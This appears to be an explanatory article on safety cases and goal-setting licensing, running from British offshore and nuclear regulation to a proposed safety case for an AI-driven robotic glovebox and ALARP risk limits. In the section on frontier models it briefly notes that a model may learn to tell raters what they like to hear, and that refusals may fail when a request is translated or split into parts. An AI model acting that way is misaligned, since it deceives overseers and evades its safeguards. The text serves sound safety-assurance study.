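# Safety cases and non-prescriptive licensing for advanced AI systems

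## Licensing by rules and licensing by goals

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. British regulators require one before a company may run a nuclear reactor or an offshore oil platform, and safety cases are also used for military equipment. They are part of non-prescriptive licensing, in which the regulator sets the safety outcome and the operator chooses how to reach it, but must convince the regulator before going ahead. Policymakers have not settled whether governments could license advanced AI systems and autonomous weapons this way.

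Some ordinary words have fixed meanings in this field. A hazard is anything that can do harm. Gas under pressure in a pipe is a hazard even if it never escapes. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so two platforms that handle the same gas can carry very different risks. A licence is legal permission for an activity that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority can attach conditions to it or revoke it. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it matters most when there is little evidence. A plant whose safety is in doubt keeps running if an inspector must prove it dangerous before closing it, but stays shut if the operator must prove it safe before opening it.

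### One pipe, two kinds of rule

Prescriptive regulation states which measures an operator must take. Oil and gas pipelines reach a platform through a riser, the section that climbs from the seabed, and a broken riser can feed a fire with the contents of the pipeline. The UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Emergency Pipe-line Valve) Regulations 1989* therefore required a shut-off valve in every riser. A signal had to hold the valve open, so that loss of the signal would close it. On most fixed platforms, the valve had to sit above the highest wave crest reasonably expected. The owner had to inspect it at least every three months, close it partway at least every six, and close it fully between two and four months after each partial test. Records had to be kept on the platform for two years and at an office in the United Kingdom for five. An inspector could check compliance with nearly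 all of these requirements by taking measurements and comparing dates.

Goal-setting regulation states the outcome and leaves the means to the operator. For the same pipe, the goal might be a limit on how much gas could reach the platform after a break. An operator might meet it with the valve just described, with another valve on the seabed, or by keeping less gas in the line, but would have to show by calculation and testing that the choice was enough. British law often words its goals more loosely. The UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Prevention of Fire and Explosion, and Emergency Response) Regulations 1995* require the operator to "take appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion. An inspector cannot determine what is appropriate by measuring, so the operator has to write down its reasoning for the inspector to judge.

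### How Britain came to goal-setting

Britain developed the approach in stages over some 35 years, starting with the nuclear licence. In October 1957 staff at Windscale in north-west England began a planned release of energy that had built up in the graphite core of Pile No. 1, a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. According to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*, operating errors led to overheating and a fire, radioactive iodine-131 escaped, and the authorities confiscated contaminated dairy products. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the reactor, held the inquiry itself. According to the abstract of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, the Authority's chairman announced a committee under Sir William Penney, which sat at the works from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and reported to the chairman.

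The fault, then, was that no licensing authority was independent of the operator. Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites with the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces both the law and the new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to the fire. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early statutes.

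A licence can carry any kind of rule, however. According to TÜV UK (2022), a consultancy, the nuclear regime moved towards goals because its sites were so varied: reactors, fuel factories, waste stores and some defence establishments. Detailed rules for all of them would have taken too long and cost too much. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which succeeded the inspectorate, still follows this principle and, in its guidance to its own assessors, leaves the content and level of detail of a safety case to the operator.

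Factories, by contrast, had too many rules. A government committee under Lord Robens reported on workplace safety in June 1972 and counted nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* quotes the committee's verdict, "too much law of the wrong type", and its finding that a new regulation took five years on average to go from first draft to law, and in one case fifteen. Yet *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) notes that the law did not cover some 5 to 8 million workers at all. Inspectors could not make up for the law's weaknesses either. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, a speaker cited the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or more than 300 factories each.

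Robens also argued that so much detailed regulation had taught employers and workers to think of safety as the government's business. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 was meant to correct both faults. It put a general duty on employers to protect their workers so far as reasonably practicable, and it set up a single body, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in place of separate inspectorates for different industries. Within a year, critics objected that the committee had looked only superficially at why accidents happen, and that a law based on a theory of apathy would leave millions of people exposed to unacceptable risks.

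Meanwhile, Britain was moving towards prescription offshore. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, describes how the government started in 1964 with almost no rules. It copied its offshore licences from onshore ones of 1935, which obliged companies to obey the minister's safety instructions. The minister instructed them to follow an industry code of practice, but the code had no legal force, and the only penalty for ignoring it seems to have been loss of the licence, which was far too heavy for most breaches. In December 1965 the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank and thirteen men died. The inquiry called for a statutory code with credible sanctions, although it also warned that generalisations about such a varied industry might be "both inapt and dangerous".

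Parliament passed the enabling Act in 1971, but officials did not finish the eleven sets of regulations until 1980. The regulations on well control came last, after several of the largest fields had begun production. From 1977 the general duties of the 1974 Act also applied offshore, so two inconsistent systems ran side by side. The Department of Energy division that enforced both was also responsible for exploration and production licences.

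### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, Occidental Petroleum's production platform in the North Sea, killing 167 men; 61 survived. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, spent thirteen months on the public inquiry, and Vielvoye (1990) reported his findings in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. One of two pumps had tripped, and the night shift tried to start the other, which was down for maintenance. They did not know that a pressure safety valve was missing from its relief line, or that the blank flange in its place was not leak-tight. They should have learned this from the shift handover and from the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that shows each crew what the others have taken apart. Gas liquid leaked and exploded. The blast knocked out the power and the control room, and the fire-water system soon failed. Even if it had run, scale would have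 blocked many of its spray heads, a problem the company had long known about.

Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. When Parliament debated his report, the opposition's Frank Dobson said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen agreed that the inspectorate was short of people, but he mainly doubted whether sampling a platform's equipment could ever show how well a company manages safety. A larger team might have found the blocked spray heads, but it seems much less likely to have found a handover that failed on a particular night.

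Cullen also blamed the rules. Many of them imposed solutions instead of objectives, lagged behind the technology and discouraged sound innovations. People who worked under them could mistake compliance for safety. Paterson adds, from the inquiry's report, that fixed requirements deal badly with dangers that arise when components interact, which is directly relevant to the accident.

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the department that promoted production to HSE. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the burden of proof on the operator of each installation, who had to show that its management system was adequate, that it had arrangements for audit, that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it had cut the risks to the lowest level reasonably practicable.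 According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and after 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

The dispute was about formal acceptance of offshore safety cases, which some respondents from the industry thought went too far. Since 1984, major chemical plants on land had only had to send the authorities reports containing certain information. Barrell (1992), the head of HSE's new offshore division, replied in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it would make no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then decline to judge it. He also said that writing the case would help managers understand the risks of their own platform, which no inspector could do for them, and that surveillance was not the document's main purpose.

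The system still produces detailed rules, but the operator in effect writes them for one installation, and the law holds the operator to them. Paterson points out that an operator who failed to follow the procedures in its own safety case could face criminal liability, and that material changes to the case needed fresh acceptance.

### The American tradition

The United States licensed its nuclear plants much more by prescription. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two established routes. Part 50 of its regulations requires a construction permit and later an operating licence, and POWER's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* (2024) reports that 92 operating reactors were licensed under it. Part 52 combines the two steps, and the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors were the first to use it. The NRC wrote these requirements mainly for light-water reactors, which use ordinary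 water as coolant. A developer with a different design must seek exemptions from rules that do not fit, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called exemptions inefficient and unpredictable.

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework for any reactor technology by the end of 2027. The commissioners affirmed the result, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Part 53 is optional, and Parts 50 and 52 remain. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the main change is the role of probabilistic risk assessment, which works through the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how often each would occur. Under the older parts, this analysis mostly supplements the fixed requirements. Under Part 53, the applicant proposes its own risk measures and targets, and uses the analysis to determine which equipment counts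 as important to safety and to shape emergency planning.

An old argument for working this way comes from WASH-1400, an early American risk study. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) recalls its finding that small pipe breaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than the large accidents that engineers had designed for. The missing valve and lost message at Piper Alpha were failures of this kind. But Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) warns that developers who use this freedom will have to build robust risk models and do more of the analysis themselves.

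The rules are still changing. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision affecting Parts 50, 52 and 53, and POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that Nieh hopes to send the commissioners a final version around the turn of the year. On 22 October the agency completed a narrower rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from reactors sponsored by the energy and defence departments. Applicants must still identify where the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

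Opponents of the October rule fear that it could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replies that it will continue to do its own reviews, but it will have fewer experienced people to do them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The loss matters more under Part 53 than under the old rules, because finding flaws in an applicant's risk model takes more skill than checking a design against a list.

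### A scale, and the case for each end

So the American system has moved towards goals, while the British system has kept rules. The UK Government's *Requirements for Emergency Shut-down Valves on Certain Major Accident Hazard Pipelines* still makes the riser valve compulsory, but the valve must now be as far down the riser as is reasonably practicable, provided that people can safely inspect and test it there. The 1989 version specified measurements but also set a goal, requiring the owner to protect the valve from fire and impact so far as reasonably practicable.

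Cullen mixed rules and goals. He wanted lifeboat places for 150% of the crew and smoke hoods that would last at least ten minutes. Many in the industry had expected him to make seabed valves compulsory too, but he instead asked operators to show that they had made adequate provision against the hazards of risers and pipelines. In nuclear regulation, ONR treats a legal duty as goal-setting only if the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualifies it; operators must meet all other duties exactly as written. Official codes and guidance cover much of the ground between rules and goals. When researchers interviewed managers at 21 offshore companies for HSE's evaluation, the drawback the managers mentioned most often was a drift back to prescription, chiefly through the 1995 fire regulations and the accompanying code of practice.

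Rules have advantages that safety specialists sometimes understate. A company knows what will pass before it spends money, an inspector can check quickly, a court can tell whether a breach has occurred, and a small firm doesn't need to hire risk analysts. Some managers in HSE's evaluation complained of paperwork, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Woolfson, a critic of the offshore regime, argues that the industry used the language of "modern goal-setting" to fend off specific targets and keep wide discretion. If a goal is vague and the regulator is timid, the regime may differ very little from self-regulation.

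The argument for licensing by goals is strongest where technology changes faster than officials can write rules, as it did in the nine years between the offshore Act of 1971 and the last regulations made under it. Goals also let operators address the hazards of each installation, and operators can no longer excuse a missing precaution by saying that no rule required it. These benefits depend on a regulator with the staff and confidence to reject a poor safety case. Where engineers already understand a failure and agree on the remedy, a plain rule achieves the same result with less work, so there is little reason to make every operator justify a valve in its platform's riser.

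### What a frontier AI model is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions about medicine or law, and, with access to a computer, carry out long tasks largely on its own. Its core is a neural network, a set of numbers, commonly hundreds of billions of them, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output.

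A training program, not a developer, sets those numbers. Developers split enormous quantities of text into small units called tokens, and for each passage the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. In further training, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

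The makers thus choose the network's layout, the data and the scoring, but they do not directly choose the behaviour. The designer of an offshore platform can point to the riser valve on a drawing and explain why it closes when the signal fails. Nobody can identify the numbers that lead a model to refuse a dangerous request and work out from them that it will also refuse the same request in another language or split into parts. The same numbers are used in many unrelated tasks, and although researchers can trace some of what happens inside these networks, they cannot trace nearly enough to predict behaviour in general.

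Scoring a model's answers does not show what it has learned either, because a model that tells the truth and one that has learned what its raters like to hear may give identical answers on every example the raters saw. Developers therefore rely mainly on running a model to find out what it does, and users sometimes discover abilities that nobody had thought to test.

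## What a safety case contains

A widely quoted definition of the safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-056, used in British defence procurement. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, repeats the definition. It requires a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use in particular surroundings. A safety case for a robot arm must therefore cover the arm doing a stated job in a stated place, not the arm in general.

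The standard also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The safety case is the whole argument and all its evidence, which a company may keep in several archives. The report summarises that argument and evidence at one stage of the project. People often use "safety case" to mean the document the regulator receives, which may be only the report.

### From the top claim to the evidence

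Every safety case has a top claim, such as "this plant is safe enough to operate". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, which rules out aims and promises. The operating context sets the scope of the top claim by specifying the job, the materials, the people nearby and the conditions in which the system will work. If someone later gives the system a different job, the claim no longer applies, however good the evidence was.

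A safety case supports its top claim, that the system is "safe enough", with narrower claims because no instrument can measure it directly. Those claims rest on still narrower ones, until evidence can settle the narrowest. The evidence may be a test result, a calculation, an inspection record or an expert's judgement. Each step in the argument needs a written reason why the claims or evidence below it are enough to establish the claim above.

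*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds the side-claim, a condition on which an argument step depends. Suppose a safety case splits "the plant is safe" into one sub-claim for each hazard, such as fire or flooding. Every sub-claim could be true and the plant still dangerous if the list omits a hazard. The side-claim is that the list is complete and that the analysis covers hazards in combination. The safety case must either support the side-claim like any other claim or label it an assumption, which the case relies on without proving.

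A safety case will still have residual doubts, which are known weaknesses that the author records and accepts because they are too small to change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby say authors should examine every credible objection until they are confident that none is left that could reverse the decision. They also want each argument step to be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are true. Other specialists accept steps that only make the claim likely, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the gap this leaves may hide a safety flaw. They acknowledge that deductive steps do not make the conclusion certain, because the premises are still only plausible. However, the uncertainty then lies in written premises that a reviewer can find and challenge.

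### Why test results need an argument

Developers learn what an AI model does mainly by running it, so they can easily produce thousands of test results. Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this supports a claim about "something measured", but the regulator needs a claim about "something useful", for instance that users will not get dangerous help from the model. To support that second claim, the developer has to argue that the 1,000 requests resemble what real users will send, that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, and that the company is releasing the same model it tested. If any of this is wrong, another thousand refusals of the same kind add almost no support for the claim the regulator needs.

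*Combining software evidence*, a paper on safety arguments for software, treats argument and evidence as equally necessary. Argument without evidence is unfounded, and the paper calls evidence without argument "unexplained". The second fault is harder to notice because a thick file of results looks reassuring, and it is hard to see what is missing if nobody has stated what the results are meant to establish. In a structured argument, a missing test shows up as a claim without supporting evidence.

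Testing alone cannot establish the levels of safety that some industries need. The standard for airliners is a critical failure rate of one per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that to show this by testing, a single copy of the system would have to run without failure for about 115,000 years. Certifiers therefore need an argument that combines a feasible amount of testing with other reasons to trust the system, such as knowledge of how engineers designed and checked it.

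### Toulmin's model and the two notations

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published the model of argument that underlies both common notations in 1958. In his best-known example, the claim is that a man called Harry is a British subject, and the data are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant connecting them is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and its backing is the nationality laws. The word "presumably" qualifies the claim, and a rebuttal names exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners. In a safety case, the evidence corresponds to Toulmin's data, the reasoning in an argument step to his warrant, and a reviewer's objection to his rebuttal.

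Toulmin's diagram works well for one step of an argument, but a safety case has many. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a record from Britain's national assessment of university research, describes how researchers at the University of York dealt with this in a project with Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and other companies. The companies needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's concepts with a software engineering method that breaks a high-level goal into smaller ones. They called the result the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Tim Kelly developed it further at York and worked out methods for building and maintaining the diagrams. The notation was needed because safety cases often communicated their arguments poorly (Kelly, 2003).

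A GSN diagram shows claims (called goals) as rectangles and evidence (called solutions) as circles. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how the author has divided a goal. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) is the third version of the official definition.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a consultancy that Robin Bloomfield and Peter Froome founded after working on software for reactor protection. It has three main symbols, one for each word in its name. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version, limits authors to five kinds of argument step: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim with another that implies it, dividing a claim into parts, calculating one value from others, and bringing in evidence.

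An author can express the same argument in either notation. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the simpler technique, claim trees, as a reduced form of GSN. Some specialists prefer ordinary prose to both. A diagram makes it easy to see which claims lack support, but a line between two boxes does not explain why one claim follows from the other, and a neat diagram can hide the lack of an explanation.

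### The robotic glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed container in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material through gloves built into the wall. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes the start of a safety case for a glovebox in which robot arms do the work. The team, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the engineering company AtkinsRéalis and the University of York, had a real glovebox with two robot arms, but the AI was hypothetical. It would use cameras on the box and on the end of an arm to recognise a sample and take it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. The published case was about 40% complete and stopped before presenting any evidence. It is a good example of how to build a safety case, but it cannot show that such a robot would be safe.

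The team used SACE, a method from York for writing safety cases for autonomous systems. They listed the points where the robot would have to make a decision, and for each possible action they compared the real state of the box with the system's estimate of it. In one hazardous scenario, an arm carrying an object keeps moving when its own mounting frame is in the way, and the collision could damage the frame and breach the box. In another, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool and spreads contamination. The team turned each scenario into a requirement. To prevent the collision, a moving arm must keep a safe distance from the mounting frame.

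*Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, by ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, supplies the levels above this requirement. The two agencies ran a pilot in which companies and regulators discussed how AI might be introduced at nuclear sites, and the document includes the outline of a mock case that Adelard wrote for it. Adelard's top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Adelard replaced this with the claim that the system meets its requirements, using the side-claim that a system which meets them is acceptable. It then divided this claim into meeting the requirements at the start and meeting them in future.

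Together, the two cases give the upper part of a branch. The lower part in the table below is illustrative, and its figures are invented because nobody has published the evidence. A real case would first have to define its context, because the pilot discussed highly radioactive material, while the Atomic Energy Authority's glovebox was for low-activity samples.

| Part of the case | Content | Origin |
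|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The glovebox is acceptably safe | Adelard's mock case |
| Context | A sealed box with controlled lighting and pressure, handling known types of object | Mulvana and colleagues |
| Side-claim | A glovebox that meets its safety requirements is acceptably safe | Adelard's mock case |
| Sub-claim | The glovebox meets its requirements from the start | Adelard's mock case |
| Sub-claim | A travelling arm keeps a safe distance from its mounting frame | Mulvana and colleagues |
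| Argument step | The planned gap is larger than the worst vision error and the worst overshoot added together | Illustrative |
| Assumption | The lighting in service is the same as in the trials | Illustrative |
| Evidence | Design records give a planned gap of 50 mm; trials give a worst vision error of 10 mm and a worst overshoot of 15 mm | Illustrative |

If both errors occur together, they use up 25 mm of the gap and leave 25 mm. The arm therefore stays clear of the frame, provided that the trials found the worst errors and the assumption about lighting holds.

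### Attacking the branch

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses a different name for each target. A record of an arm hitting the frame would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. A faulty measuring instrument would be an undermining defeater, because it makes the evidence unreliable. If the trials used new motors and worn ones overshoot further, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the measurements are correct but don't support the conclusion about years of service.

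ONR and the Environment Agency report that small changes in lighting, in training data or in the condition of a motor could significantly alter an AI system's performance. A reviewer could realistically attach this defeater to the assumption in the table: a lamp may fail, and the vision system may then misjudge where the frame is. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), the challenged part of the case then counts as unsupported until somebody investigates, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim.

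The team switches off a lamp and repeats the trials. If the vision error stays at 10 mm, the team has refuted the defeater and can keep the results for the next reviewer with the same worry. If the error rises to 60 mm, it exceeds the entire planned gap, so the arm could hit the frame and the defeater is sustained. A team may accept a sustained defeater as a residual risk only if it is insignificant. A possible breach of the box is significant, so Bloomfield and colleagues require a change to the case and possibly to the system.

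The easiest change is to restrict the context to times when every lamp is working, and to add a light sensor that stops the arm. The sensor should not depend on AI, because participants in the pilot thought it would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise the failure of its own cameras or lighting. The case now needs evidence for two more sub-claims, that the sensor detects the loss of a lamp and that the arm stops in time. These changes deal only with lamp failures, and dirt on a camera lens could cause the same error.

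A better answer is to strengthen the containment so that it could withstand any force from a faulty arm, which the pilot's participants considered the key engineering change for autonomous operation. The new sub-claim would be that an arm pushing at full force cannot breach the containment. The evidence would be the arm's maximum force and the results of strength tests on the frame, walls and seals. A vision error would then no longer be enough to cause a leak. The arm would still be required to keep clear of the frame, because Mulvana and colleagues put preventing an accident ahead of limiting its effects. The designers could also use less AI, since the glovebox team found that ordinary pre-programmed movements could easily replace the AI's decisions in a significant number of cases.

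The revised case is open to new objections. The arms may be holding tools, and a cutter concentrates the same force on a much smaller area, so the strength tests must cover the sharpest tool. But the case could include a collision that only scratches the frame as a residual doubt.

The most serious defeater, which comes from the published case itself, is that the team may have missed a hazardous scenario. Adelard's side-claim depends on the list of requirements, which in turn depends on the team having found every such scenario. Mulvana and colleagues acknowledge that SACE gave them no way to check that they had considered all the relevant environmental conditions, and that they relied on peer review instead of a systematic method. Peer reviewers can easily overlook the same things as the team, particularly if they share a background. A scenario that everyone missed would have no branch in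 the case to repair, unlike a lamp failure.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same strict rule to advanced AI: a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Since new threats can appear after a system is in use, the paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, engineers still handle defeaters ad hoc, describe them inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them.

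### Patterns, reviewers and revisions

Authors of safety cases can base some arguments on patterns, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines as reusable argument structures together with the types of evidence they need. AMLAS divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages, and at the end of each stage the author fills in a pattern with that stage's results. If verification shows that a component misses its requirements, the developers may have to go back to the training data or even to the requirements. Mulvana and colleagues suggest using AMLAS for the glovebox's vision system.

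Bloomfield and Rushby would like reviewers to approve such standard pieces of argument in advance, so that they can concentrate on what is specific to each system. That would save a lot of work, but an author can copy a pattern into a setting where its side-claims are false. For example, a pattern for cameras in a bright factory may assume steady lighting, and somebody has to check that assumption again for a glovebox. Researchers have started to write templates for frontier AI as well.

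Developers know their system best, but they also want it approved and tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want developers to search deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and outside evaluators to raise more. Reviewers judge whether the developers' reasons are good enough rather than rewriting the case, and they may commission their own analyses. Under ASEMS, reviewers should be qualified and, where necessary, independent. The glovebox team suggested a panel of assessors from the customer and the regulator, and recommended that nuclear safety committees include members who understand AI in detail. An independent reviewer without that knowledge might check every document and still miss the effect of a failed lamp.

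Work on the case begins with the first concept of a system and continues while it is in use. At a minimum, ASEMS calls for a safety case report at the full business case and before acceptance, user trials, production and entry into service. Later reports should include data on safety-related events and the responses to them. In a glovebox, for example, motors wear, staff replace lamps and new kinds of sample arrive, and any of these changes can make an initially true assumption false. Adelard therefore included a separate claim about future performance.

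Software can change faster than physical parts such as motors wear. Participants in the nuclear pilot recommended locking the AI's algorithms and controlling every modification, and they doubted that anyone could justify using a continuously learning system for safety work. They also advised operators who move an AI system to a new task to assume that its existing training data are no longer adequate. But operators can't lock components they don't control, and Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which the supplier may update without notice. The operator's safety case, even if carefully reviewed, may then describe a system that the operator no longer runs.

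Mulvana and colleagues expect the safety case for the AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least until organisations have more practice.

### Documents that resemble a safety case

A risk assessment identifies hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. ASEMS puts one at the core of every safety case, but a safety case also claims that the risk is acceptable. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the safety case has failed because that claim is false, even though the risk assessment may be complete and correct.

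A compliance checklist records whether the operator has taken the measures on a list. If the operator replaces one of those measures with something better, the checklist will show a failure, even though the safety case may be stronger than before. A glovebox operator could also tick "cameras calibrated every month" while the arm was still liable to hit the frame in poor light. A safety case normally includes evidence of compliance with the law and relevant standards, but it must also explain why the measures are enough for the particular system.

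An audit report contains an outsider's findings, usually on whether an organisation has followed a standard or its own procedures. The auditor must correct the report if its reasoning is wrong, whereas the operator must correct a safety case. The two can be used together. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes basing AI audits on structured safety arguments, so that auditors would have a definite argument to examine.

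AI developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing the model, its safeguards and its evaluation results. If a card only reports results, a reader cannot tell whether the developer should still have released the model had an important result come out the other way. In a safety case, the reader can trace which claims would lose their support and whether the top claim would fall. Some cards do argue from evaluations to a conclusion about a particular risk, and those passages are fragments of a safety case that deserve the same scrutiny as a full one.

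A safety framework is a developer's own policy for managing severe risks across all its models. It may state which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. A safety case needs evidence that applies to a particular system in a particular use, so a developer cannot finish one before training the model, as it can with a framework. A framework may require a safety case before each release, and the developer would then have to show that the new model, with its actual safeguards, meets the framework's limits.

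## How safe is safe enough

The top claim for the robotic glovebox was that it is acceptably safe. Judging that claim requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. British regulators compare the risk with numerical limits and ask whether the operator could reasonably do more to reduce it.

### Three bands of risk

The numerical limits come from a framework for nuclear power stations, which HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended to other industries. The framework sorts risks by the chance that an activity will kill a particular person in a given year. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 for either is broadly acceptable. A risk between those limits is tolerable, meaning society is willing to live with it for the benefits, but only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable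 (ALARP).

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* illustrates the two limits with examples. An unacceptable risk is too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing or mining. A broadly acceptable risk is similar to that of crossing the road or taking a routine flight. HSE warned in 1992 that other industries need not have exactly the same limits as nuclear power, because people accept some risks more readily than others. The figures therefore do not automatically apply to AI.

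HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites, calls risks in the middle band tolerable only when they are ALARP. ONR is clear that the ALARP duty applies to every risk, whatever its size, so it does not stop at the band's lower limit, as HSE's wording can suggest. An operator that ignores a cheap improvement may be breaking the law even if the risk is already tiny, although inspectors are unlikely to pursue the matter. An old plant can still be above the upper limit after its owner has done everything reasonably practicable.

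ONR turns the bands into nine numerical tests, each with an upper and a lower value. A draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) revises the tests, and the final version is expected in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). The upper value is the basic safety level. The draft renames the lower value from the basic safety objective to the regulatory focus level. An objective is something to aim for, whereas the new level only marks the point below which inspectors stop spending time on a risk, provided that the estimate is credible.

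| What the limit applies to | Unacceptable above (per year) | Little regulatory attention below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker, all causes at work | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of any individual from radiation in an accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents at one facility giving someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts, enough to cause radiation sickness | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
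| All accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The last row covers societal risk, the risk that a single accident kills many people, and includes people who would die of the radiation years later. Outside the nuclear industry, HSE has suggested a much looser limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people.

ONR's figures have no legal force of their own. Inspectors use them to decide where to look and when to consider enforcement. A plant whose risk exceeds a basic safety level may keep running only if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. ONR then wants a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible.

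### Gross disproportion

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from coal mining. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to secure the roof and sides of every road that miners travelled. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017), an owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith described the test as weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner had a defence if the two were grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". An owner who showed only that the sacrifice somewhat outweighed the risk would therefore lose.

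Written as a formula, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if

C > D × (p₀ − p₁) × T × N × V

C is the cost of the measure and D is the disproportion factor. The yearly chance of the accident is p₀ without the measure and p₁ with it. T is the number of years, N is the number of deaths, and V is the value of preventing one death. No court has set a value for D. ONR's guidance cites John Locke, a former head of HSE, who suggested up to 3 for risks to workers and, for the public, about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is higher.

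Suppose a measure costs £2m and would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 20 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, at a plant with 25 years left to run. The yearly chance falls by 9 in 100,000, which adds up to 0.00225 over 25 years. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.045 deaths averted. If V, the value of preventing one death, is £2m, that benefit is worth £90,000. Even if the operator had to spend up to 10 times the benefit, its limit would be £900,000, so it may refuse the measure.

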